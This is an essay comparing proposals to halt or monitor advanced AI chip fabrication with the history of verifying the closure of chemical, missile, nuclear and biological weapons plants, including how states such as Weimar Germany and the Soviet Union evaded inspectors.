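# What the Dismantling of Weapons Industries Teaches About Halting Advanced Chip Production

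## What would a halt to advanced chip production involve?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models. Only a handful of factories, called fabs, can make the most advanced ones, and those fabs depend on machines and memory that even fewer companies supply. Some AI researchers argue that if AI systems became too dangerous to keep improving, governments could stop these fabs from making new chips, which would slow or stop the training of more powerful systems.

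A halt would stop the production of new AI chips, whether the fabs are left idle, converted to make other goods or demolished. No government has tried one, but governments have closed plants in other strategic industries, including those that made chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles and military aircraft. Those closures are the nearest thing to evidence about how a chip halt would go.

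A halt would have to stop a large and growing industry. *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035* (Han, 2026) reports estimates that world semiconductor output will pass $1 trillion in 2026, four years earlier than forecast, and reach $1.5 trillion by 2030. An executive at the trade association SEMI counted nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030, and expected plans for another 50 in the five years after that. AI is driving much of this growth. In May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) estimated that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion in capital spending for the year, most of it for AI infrastructure, and found that chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint on the build-out. If that's right, buyers would feel a halt quickly, since they already want more chips than the factories can make.

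### Making an AI chip

Making a chip begins with designing it. Engineers lay out billions of transistors in software, and the finished layout becomes a set of masks, which act as stencils when light prints the circuit onto silicon. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Google designs its own chips, and in September DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) listed demand for them among the strains on supply. Huawei is the best-known designer in China.

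Nvidia and Google don't own fabs, so they send their designs to companies that do, in most cases the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A fab starts with a polished disc of silicon, called a wafer, and builds the circuit up in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it and etch away the surplus. They repeat this cycle for months, through hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries dozens of processors.

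TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors in AI chips. If Anyone Builds It estimates its market share at around 90 percent. As of 2025, most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process, the "five-nanometre" node, which probably ran in only two or three plants. The plants involved change whenever designers move to a newer process, so a treaty that named specific plants would soon be out of date. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind TSMC, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is further behind.

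Printing the pattern is probably the hardest part to copy. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can do it, with optics from the German firm Zeiss. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses longer-wavelength light and can produce advanced chips only by exposing the same layer repeatedly, though DIGITIMES reports that Chinese researchers have outlined a way to extend its capabilities.

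An AI processor needs memory that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. It is made in separate fabs, mainly by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Packaging then places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a shared base, with very dense wiring between them. TSMC does much of this work too. After testing, contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards and install the boards in servers, which go to data centres.

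*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, each a position that some country can occupy. A halt could leave most of these alone if it stopped one step that is essential and has no substitute. EUV machines, leading fabs and HBM all seem to qualify for now.

A separate question is which governments could order a halt. Liu and Turobov distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place, and the two can differ a lot. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its firms and four on its territory. They caution that neither a headquarters nor a work site gives a government control by itself. Taiwan could immediately send officials into a TSMC fab. The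 United States has considerable influence over the same fab through export rules, American customers and diplomacy, but it lacks that direct access.

### Three proposals for the factories

In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger made the most drastic of the current proposals, which is to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them.

Krueger proposes closing the leading fabs, which would also end much of the business of the firms around them, under an international agreement that lets countries check on one another. Governments would compensate the companies, buy back stray chips, perhaps at well above the market price, and monitor people who had worked in the industry so that none of them secretly restarted production. Krueger thinks the public debate has taken for granted that governments must either let AI spread and accept that terrorists may use it to make biological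 weapons, or lock it down and watch what everybody does with a computer. In his view, removing the hardware avoids both, because nobody has to spy on ordinary users if the machines for building dangerous systems don't exist.

Krueger expects the shutdown to be easy once governments want it, since the most important firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. He is probably right that production would be easy to stop, because fabs are huge, fragile buildings that use a lot of power and whose locations are known. It is less certain that production would stay stopped, and Krueger himself thinks the plan gets weaker every year as chipmaking skill spreads and more chips accumulate outside the fabs. His claim that consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have barely improved lately, seems less convincing. The fabs that make AI processors also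 make phone processors, and people would miss the supply of new phones even if they didn't miss the improvements.

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) would leave the fabs standing. It aims to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until somebody knows how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country. The plan depends on wide membership. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

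The treaty works mainly by limiting the computation used to train any one model. Training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations by the proposal's figures, four times the limit. The coalition would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits, so anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Separate rules would restrict research into better algorithms.

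All of this fails if new chips leave the factories unrecorded, so the main provision of the treaty's Article VI puts AI chip production under monitoring. If Anyone Builds It suggests starting with HBM production and processor fabrication, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly, while also monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines. MIRI considers this feasible because few firms are involved and because inspectors could tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large HBM capacity and its dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in AI models. The commentary notes that these distinctions reflect current designs, which will change.

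Production may continue only where inspectors can track the chips. Inspectors also oversee the decommissioning or repurposing of a fab, and they stop monitoring the plant once they are satisfied with the work. How thorough that work was then matters a lot, because a decommissioned fab may still have its shell, utilities and perhaps some of its tools, and a state that wanted to cheat might well begin there.

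Under paragraphs 4 and 5, in the version that the commentary discusses, treaty members may sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only to other members. Chip sales between members are presumed approved, but equipment sales are not, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can make chips for many. That difference also bears directly on how long any closure would last. MIRI particularly worries that a country could join, build up a chip industry with other members' help, and then leave the treaty with the industry intact.

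The ban on sales to outsiders also gives states a reason to join, because only members could make and own AI chips without provoking a response from other states. Outsiders could still rent computing time on chips inside the treaty area, where inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. The commentary leaves open whether to end that access too.

MIRI also proposes a fallback in which the parties would ban all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Fewer chips would be diverted, but the ban would also rule out useful work those chips might have done outside AI research and development, so MIRI prefers monitored production. A ban would still require inspectors to confirm that each fab had shut down or was making only other kinds of chip. That may be easier than tracking every processor to where it is installed, but it would mean inspecting some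 of the most secretive factories in the world.

The third proposal treats a growing supply of chips as part of the solution. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it as Plan A on 9 July 2026. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) set out the plan as a year-by-year scenario. They describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and as the least bad plan they currently know of. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and they all advance together under a ceiling that both governments raise in step.

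Fabs would keep running throughout Plan A. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors into the factories to check that they comply. New chips would go to data centres that the other side can inspect. Most existing chips would also have to move to such sites once investigators had found them.

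Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten, responds to critics who said such regulation would create a surveillance state. He says factories would have to register and accept inspection, much as American makers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already do. He guesses that chipmaking would move from the middle of American industries, ranked by regulatory burden, to about the 95th percentile, and that chips would cost a few percent more. He acknowledges that this is a rough guess, and a chip expert he asked put the starting point as low as the 20th percentile. He also points out that US rules from January 2026, part of a policy of selling certain chips to China, already require chipmakers to check their customers' identity and physical security and to submit chips to an outside laboratory.

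Plan A contains one control that reaches beyond AI chips. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to double, this margin of safety would shrink, and governments might have to cap production or require designs that can't train AI.

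In the strict sense, then, only Krueger's plan and MIRI's reserve option are halts. The disagreement with Plan A is more about how long governments can keep a promise than about how dangerous AI is. Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going slowly, and cites arms control as evidence. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by his count, barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to get what it needs from an agreement within a decade or two, while the agreement still holds.

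A supporter of dismantling can turn this argument around. If a deal collapses while the fabs are running, the race resumes immediately, but if the fabs are gone, each side first has to rebuild them, and that delay might be very valuable. On the other hand, a small hidden cluster of chips would matter far more if the rest had been destroyed. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, still considers the question open. In a reply to a reader, it called Plan S, its label for a long shutdown of AI development, a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

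### Ways to close a plant, and how to judge them

"Shutting down a factory" can mean several things, and people who argue about halts often have different ones in mind.

Idling is the mildest form of halt. The operator stops the plant but leaves its equipment able to run again. In disablement, the parties choose parts to remove or damage so that the plant would need a known time to restart. Conversion changes a plant so that it makes permitted goods and can no longer readily make forbidden ones. Dismantling removes or destroys the equipment and buildings that made production possible. Krueger asks for dismantling. MIRI's reserve option could take any of these forms, depending on what the parties did with each fab.

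A leading fab can process wafers for AI chips and phone chips on the same machines, because much of the difference lies in the masks and in the later packaging, which adds the memory. If TSMC turned away every AI order and made phone processors instead, it would be complying with a halt, but the plant would keep its full ability to make AI chips, just as an idle plant would. Real conversion would have to remove some of that ability, for instance by taking out the EUV machines, and then the plant could no longer make the best phone chips either.

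The value of a closure depends on three things, one of which is verifiability, or how confidently outsiders can establish that the closure is real and complete. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification, in general terms, as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Inspectors can confirm that a factory has stopped by visiting it. Showing that no other factory exists is much harder, because they have no particular site to visit.

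Durability is how long a closure lasts once the pressure that produced it weakens. Governments close industries after a defeat, under sanctions, in a moment of alarm or as part of a bargain, and all of these conditions are temporary. Reversibility is the time and cost needed to restore the lost capacity. Durability doesn't depend only on reversibility. A plant that could restart in a month may stay shut for thirty years because nobody wants what it made, and a determined government may rebuild one that its enemies destroyed. Quick reversal can also be an advantage. MIRI wants to postpone superintelligence until it is safe, not to abolish computing, and states may sign more readily if they can get their industry back. But whatever makes it easier to restart production with permission also helps a government that restarts without it.

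Weapons industries are the natural comparison because states have given up valuable and secretive weapons production while their rivals looked for proof. Ordinary industrial decline offers no such test, because when a steelworks closes, no foreign government demands to inspect it or suspects that another is hidden elsewhere. Scher and colleagues draw on the same history and set out connections between their draft and existing agreements. The most obvious difference between the two industries is who buys the product. A nerve-agent plant served its own government, and most citizens never noticed when it shut. The fabs that a halt would close supply phone makers as well as AI companies, so closing them would affect nearly everyone, including the government's own voters and armed forces.

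## How have inspectors confirmed that weapons plants were closed?

Since the late 1980s, governments have repeatedly let foreign inspectors check that weapons plants had stopped work. Four cases show how they did it: the world's chemical weapons factories, a Soviet missile plant, the plutonium reactors of the United States and Russia, and South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors' methods differed a lot, mostly because they started with different evidence. At the chemical factories they had a list of equipment to check off, but in South Africa the weapons were gone before they arrived.

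### Chemical weapons factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to get rid of their chemical weapons factories as well as their stockpiles. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that they do. The rules for factories are in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, part of the convention's annex on verification.

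A government first declares each factory, giving its exact location, the names of everyone who has owned or operated it since 1946, what it made and when, and how much it could make in a year. If the factory is still standing, the government adds a site diagram and an inventory of the buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts. It must also declare any production equipment it has sent to or received from other countries since 1946. Inspectors can catch some omissions by comparing declarations, because a transfer declared by one country should also appear in the other's declaration.

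The government must then put the factory out of action. Workers disconnect the process equipment and its controls, block the pipes with solid plates, and cut the road and rail links that heavy transport would need. They may make routine safety repairs but may not replace any process equipment.

Inspectors first arrive between 90 and 120 days after the convention takes effect for the country. They confirm that production has stopped, compare the inventory with what they find, and fit seals that will show whether anyone has restarted the plant or taken something away. They may then return up to four times a year. The government normally gets 48 hours' notice but shouldn't be able to predict when they will come. Inspectors can go anywhere in the plant and choose which inventory items to check.

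Because a closed factory could be reopened, the owner must then destroy it, demolishing the ordinary equipment and buildings along with the specialised ones while inspectors watch. Once the inspectors have accounted for every item on the inventory, they remove their seals and instruments and the routine visits end. For the factories that made the most dangerous agents, the convention allowed ten years for destruction, divided into three periods, and measured progress by how much production capacity was left. Negotiators wanted every country to feel equally secure throughout, which would have been difficult if one had destroyed everything in the first year while its rival waited until the tenth.

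Some governments wanted to keep their factories for civilian work. Conversion is harder to check than demolition because part of the plant survives. The convention requires the owner to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove every feature that distinguishes the buildings from those of a normal civilian plant, but standard equipment can stay.

A government that wants to convert a former nerve-agent plant to make ordinary industrial chemicals must send the OPCW a request. The request explains the economic need, names the chemicals and quantities the plant will make, and lists which equipment the government would keep and which it would destroy. It must also explain how the government will prevent the plant from serving as standby capacity for weapons. Inspectors visit within 90 days to check these details, and the head of the OPCW recommends conditions. The member states then decide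 together, and if any objects, they have up to 90 days to look for a compromise. Work can begin only after the government and the OPCW have agreed how inspectors will monitor the site.

The converted plant may not make, process or use any chemical on the two most restrictive of the convention's lists. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the OPCW's Executive Council decides that this poses no risk to the convention. For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, look at every activity, and take samples from any part of the plant to test for traces of forbidden chemicals. The owner must report on the plant's activities every year. After the ten years, the Executive Council decides how much monitoring to continue.

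According to the United Nations, 14 countries declared a total of 97 chemical weapons factories and finished destroying or converting them by the end of 2018. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention counts 74 destroyed and 23 converted, with seven of the converted plants still under OPCW monitoring.

The conversion test probably contributed to this good record. It works because a nerve-agent plant contains equipment that most chemical companies don't need, so inspectors know what to look for and the owner can give it up without losing the business. An AI chip fab, which can also make phone processors, has much less equipment of that kind.

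The convention also lets a government temporarily convert a former weapons factory into a plant for destroying chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production there must take at least as long as it would in a closed plant under maintenance. The rules don't set a number of months, but they do mean that inspectors and the owner have to discuss how long a restart would take.

### The gate at Votkinsk

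The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty also banned them from making more, which was harder to check than the destruction.

Inspections continued for thirteen years. At the start, American teams could visit 130 Soviet missile sites, including former production plants, and Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones. The teams checked the declarations against what they found, and later returned to confirm that sites had closed or to make short-notice checks. According to a count published by the Acronym Institute, the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the other side 540.

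Visits like these were not enough at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The missile plant there had assembled the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile under the ban, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official history, completed in 1993, describes how similar the two were. Their first stages looked alike, and they left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The main difference was inside the closed canister, where the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Inspectors had to distinguish the SS-20's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long, from the SS-25's, which was 3.07 metres long.

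Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant, which built some of the Soviet Union's most modern weapons. They could not go inside, but they watched the gate day and night and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. One railway line and one road ran through the gate, and there was no other exit.

Under the *INF Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987), the Soviet side had to announce in advance any shipment leaving the plant that was large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage, and to state whether there was a missile of that size inside. Inspectors could measure and weigh any departing vehicle to check whether it was that large and heavy. If it was too small or too light, they had to let it go.

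If a large vehicle supposedly held no missile, inspectors could look inside. If they found a container big enough to hide one, the Soviet side had to prove that the container held no missile. If the vehicle did hold a missile, inspectors could measure the canister from the outside and use an imaging machine to see the missile's stages. Eight times a year, they could also have the front of a canister opened and measure the missile without taking it out.

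The United States chose not to install scales at Votkinsk, so the inspectors didn't weigh the vehicles. In December 1989 the two governments agreed on a simpler rule in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. Soviet staff would open every railcar and lorry cargo section at least 14 metres long so that the inspectors could see in. Fourteen metres was the agreed length of an SS-20 without its front section. Either government could go back to weighing after six months' notice, once the two had agreed on the scales.

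But inspectors couldn't tell which missile was in a canister by looking into the railcar. Before the imaging machine worked, their best evidence came from the eight openings a year, for which they picked missiles at random. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant shipped 80 missiles a year. If one were an SS-20, eight openings would have a one in ten chance of finding it. If 20 were, the chance of finding at least one would be about nine in ten. Random checks would therefore probably miss a single illegal missile but catch a production run, which was the violation that mattered militarily.

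The imaging machine, an X-ray system called CargoScan, allowed inspectors to check every missile. It did not come into use until March 1990, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet engineers had to put up a building for it, and Soviet officials had to approve the equipment. Even after American experts tested it and declared it ready, the plant's officials raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape.

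On 1 March, plant officials announced that a railcar carrying a missile would leave the plant, then refused to let the Americans scan it. The car stood under constant watch in a building in the American compound while the two governments argued. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were taking it away. The American commander protested, ordered photographs and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which it did. Two more missile cars left later that day after manual inspection but without a scan.

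Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the plant and agreed on technical changes. By the end of the month, the inspectors were scanning railcars.

The Soviet objections may have been sincere, since plant managers have good reason to worry about foreigners X-raying their newest missile. But an inspected government can find grounds to object to almost any instrument, and inspectors can then do little except report the objection. The arrangement survived because both governments still wanted the treaty to work.

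The Soviet Union had a matching right to monitor a plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. Hercules still made other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviet inspectors decided not to install an imaging machine. Under the 1989 memorandum, they could look directly at any missile stage above an agreed size, which was simpler and probably gave them more information. The monitoring was expensive. American officials initially expected their inspections and escorts at all the treaty's sites to require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

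Gate monitoring under the INF Treaty ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. The Russian monitors left Utah, but the association reported that an American team stayed at Votkinsk under START, the treaty on longer-range weapons. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the team was to record the unique identifier inscribed on each SS-25 and each newer SS-27 missile as it left the plant.

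The inspectors had good evidence that Votkinsk was not shipping SS-20s, at least after CargoScan began operating, but they knew very little about what happened inside the plant. If the plant had kept its SS-20 tooling in working order, or even stockpiled parts, the inspectors could not have detected it until something large came through the gate.

### Plutonium reactors

Russia's last three plutonium production reactors were difficult to close because they supplied most of the heat and electricity for the cities around them, according to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2001). The United States had shut all 14 of its own by 1989. In June 1994 the two countries signed an agreement to shut down the reactors still running and to stop using newly made plutonium in weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (1994) has published the text, including an annex that names the reactors.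 But Bellona reports that Russia would not let the agreement take effect until it had another source of energy.

A new agreement in September 1997 barred both countries from restarting any plutonium production reactor they had already shut down. Russia would keep its last three running for the time being, but had until the end of 2000 to change their cores so that they no longer produced weapons-grade plutonium.

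The United States and Russia could check each other's closed reactors. The National Museum of American Diplomacy's *U.S.-Russia Plutonium Agreement Plaque* commemorates a 1998 monitoring visit to Hanford, in Washington State, where the reactor had been disabled since 1987. A closed reactor is fairly easy to check because a running one gives off a great deal of heat, and restarting a disabled one would take a lot of visible work.

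For the three running reactors, monitors instead had to follow the plutonium into secure storage, where they could account for it. *Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement*, from the US nuclear weapons agency NNSA, put the total at nine tonnes or more once Russia had finished processing the fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so this was enough for more than a thousand.

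The conversion of the cores did not go as planned. The Arms Control Association reported that by 2003 the United States was going to pay for power stations to replace the reactors, and that the reactor at Zheleznogorsk would have to run until its replacement was due in 2011.

The monitors could be confident about the reactors that nobody still needed. They had to accept a weaker arrangement for the reactors that civilians depended on, and it lasted much longer than intended. That arrangement also required continuous accounting of the stored plutonium, because a government that left the agreement could use the plutonium without the repairs that a disabled reactor would need.

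### South Africa's missing bombs

In the other three cases, inspectors could look at a plant or at what came out of it, but in South Africa they had to find out what had happened years earlier.

The South African government built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and had secretly dismantled all seven of its devices by 1991. That year it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreeing not to have nuclear weapons, and opened its nuclear plants to the IAEA. It gave the agency a list of its nuclear material, including a large and previously undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium, the kind that can be used in a bomb. The government did not mention a weapons programme in the list, and it had no legal duty to explain what the uranium had been for.

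Other governments had long suspected that South Africa had a weapons programme, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. Inspectors therefore had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had ever made.

If inspectors have an enrichment plant's old operating records, they can calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced and compare the result with what the government shows them. Natural uranium contains a little less than one percent of the isotope uranium-235. The plant separates natural uranium into a small amount of material with more of that isotope and a large amount with less. This process neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the quantity that went in should equal the quantity in the product and the waste, apart from losses.

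The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Olli Heinonen, 2014) recounts that in September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" at two enrichment plants after first comparing their possible output with the declared stock of uranium. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. Inspectors could then count the uranium used in the weapons, and by September they found that the pilot plant's possible output was consistent with the declared stock, though they had not finished accounting for the low-enriched uranium.

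von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who described the work for the IAEA in 1995, stress how much it demanded. South Africa's nuclear industry was large, and the inspectors needed extensive help from the authorities to get into disused plants and operating archives. De Klerk's announcement then gave them a second job, which was to establish that the weapons themselves were gone.

Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, gives an insider's account of the IAEA's work in South Africa. Kelley was the only vetted weapons engineer on the agency's staff. The investigation of the weapons took about 30 person-days in the field, while his colleagues spent hundreds of person-days on the uranium accounts. The weapons work was especially difficult because South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons' remains and most of the records before anyone arrived. The first lesson Kelley draws from his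 career is that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly.

Access made up for some of the missing evidence. South Africa invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with the programme, and it granted every request to see other industrial and scientific organisations. The two sides had agreed that inspectors could not investigate the foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or ask about military delivery systems. Kelley thinks these limits were reasonable and did not hinder the inspectors.

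The inspectors once unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium at a site used for test firings. They learned that it came from a workshop where people had handled both natural and highly enriched uranium and contaminated one with the other. If the government had been less helpful, the finding could have gone unexplained for years.

The IAEA had a clear overall picture within six months and officially finished checking South Africa's first declaration by 1995. Until 2004, it kept monitoring certain machine tools and presses that could have been used for weapons as well as civilian industry. By then they had been dispersed to other industries, and the agency decided its money was better spent elsewhere. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. Work on some of the uranium waste took until 2012.

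Kelley writes that South Africa's statements about its weapons all proved true "as far as could be determined". That judgement would be difficult to check now because in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the daily work of the inspections. Some of them turned up in 2008, but somebody shredded them.

### The completeness problem

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, which accurately describes everything it lists, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. The difficulty of showing that a declaration is complete is called the completeness problem. South Africa is a standard case for teaching the distinction, and it comes up in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American national laboratory.

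The South African uranium accounts were about as good a test of completeness as inspectors are likely to get, because they started from what the plants could have made, not just what the government chose to show. But no set of accounts is exact. If a plant made 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over its lifetime, and inspectors could establish the total only to within three percent, they could miss 30 kilograms. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for a bomb. Better records would narrow the margin but not eliminate it.

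The accounts also cover only the plants that inspectors know about. If a secret enrichment plant had its own supply of uranium, the figures for the declared plants could still balance.

The IAEA's confidence in South Africa therefore rested on the government's cooperation as well as on calculations. The government had given up its weapons by choice, and what its officials said agreed with what inspectors found in the plants and archives. Inspectors had no such cooperation when problems arose with North Korea's declaration at about the same time. Even in 2010, the agency concluded only that it had found "no indication" of undeclared nuclear material or activities in South Africa, as Heinonen quotes it, which is weaker than saying that there was none.

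In all four cases, inspectors could show that a known site had stopped making the prohibited item, or at least had stopped shipping it, but they could not rule out other sites. The INF Treaty's short-notice inspections covered only places that one side had declared at some point. The plutonium agreement applied only to the reactors on its list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspections of former weapons factories go only to declared ones. A member can demand a challenge inspection somewhere else, but it must first suspect a particular place.

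How much this matters depends on how hard the missing site would be to hide. A secret reactor would give off heat, and a secret force of SS-20s would have needed launchers, bases and crews, all of which satellites or spies might notice. But a chemical weapons plant can look much like an ordinary chemical plant, and both Iraq and Syria hid parts of their chemical weapons programmes from inspectors.

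## How did states hide or rebuild forbidden industries?

Governments have cheated on almost every kind of arms inspection, and on some treaties that had no inspectors. Some kept plants or weapons they had promised to give up. Others attempted reconstitution, or rebuilding a capacity after it had been dismantled. Germany did a good deal of both after the First World War, and the Soviet Union, Iraq and Syria later hid banned work. In most of these cases, inspectors suspected cheating long before they could prove it, and the proof often depended on an insider.

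### Germany after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and poison gas. Only factories approved by the Allies could make weapons. To enforce these terms, the Allies sent several hundred officers to Germany as the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, led by the French general Charles Nollet.

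The commission had stronger powers than most later inspectors. Its officers visited thousands of factories and could order the owners to destroy machines. By its own count, Krupp, Germany's best-known gunmaker, lost more than 9,000 machines and about 800,000 tools and moulds from its works in Essen. Across the country, the commission oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of artillery pieces and millions of rifles. Most of the factories survived by making other products. Krupp, for example, turned to locomotives and farm machinery.

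Germany managed to keep mostly its skilled people. In 1922 several German shipbuilders, with the navy's quiet support, opened a submarine design office in the Netherlands. It sold designs to foreign navies, and foreign shipyards built the boats, so German engineers kept designing submarines and testing them at sea while Germany had none. One of these boats, built in Finland in the early 1930s, was the model for the first submarines of Hitler's navy. Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the first one entered service eleven days later.

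Krupp made a similar arrangement for artillery with the Swedish firm Bofors. Aircraft and tanks were harder to hide because pilots and crews need a lot of open space to train, and people nearby would see them. The Soviet Union had plenty of space and wanted German technology. The aircraft maker Junkers agreed in 1922 to build planes at Fili, near Moscow. The German army opened a flying school at Lipetsk in 1925 and later a tank school near Kazan, and tested chemical weapons at a third site. The army paid for some of this through a front company with an ordinary commercial name, and officers nominally resigned before they travelled.

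The control commission caught many violations inside Germany, but it had no right to inspect anything in the Netherlands, Sweden or the Soviet Union. The results of a general inspection in late 1924 were bad enough that the Allies delayed withdrawing their troops from the Cologne area. But Junkers gave away the Soviet arrangement. The company had lost money at Fili, blamed the army, and sent members of parliament a memorandum of its grievances. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story in December 1926, about four years after the Junkers agreement. Later that month the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described the secret dealings in parliament, and the government fell the next day.

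Surprisingly little followed. The Allies withdrew their inspectors at the end of January 1927, as already agreed, and the school at Lipetsk trained airmen until 1933. Germans who revealed such activities risked prison. In 1931 a court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months for publishing an article about secret military aviation.

The inspectors destroyed a great deal of equipment, but the engineers went abroad and continued their work. A chip halt that covered only some countries would have the same weakness if experienced engineers could move to a country it didn't cover. The German case also shows that discovering violations achieves little unless other governments are willing to act on them. By 1926 Britain and France put better relations with Germany ahead of confronting it over its airmen.

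### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It came into force in 1975, with no inspectors and no system for checking what members declared. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded the work it banned. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites.

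Biopreparat's civilian cover was convincing because its institutes published ordinary research and some of its plants made real medicines. Several production plants were meant to stay in reserve and switch to weapons only if war seemed close, so a visitor on a normal day might have found no weapons production. Western intelligence agencies had satellite photographs of some of the sites, but a pharmaceutical plant looks the same from above whatever its purpose.

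One accident nearly exposed the wider Soviet programme. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which was not part of Biopreparat, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons laboratory, but some respected Western scientists considered the meat story plausible, and nobody from outside could go and check. One of those scientists, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, took a team to the city in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They published the result in 1994.

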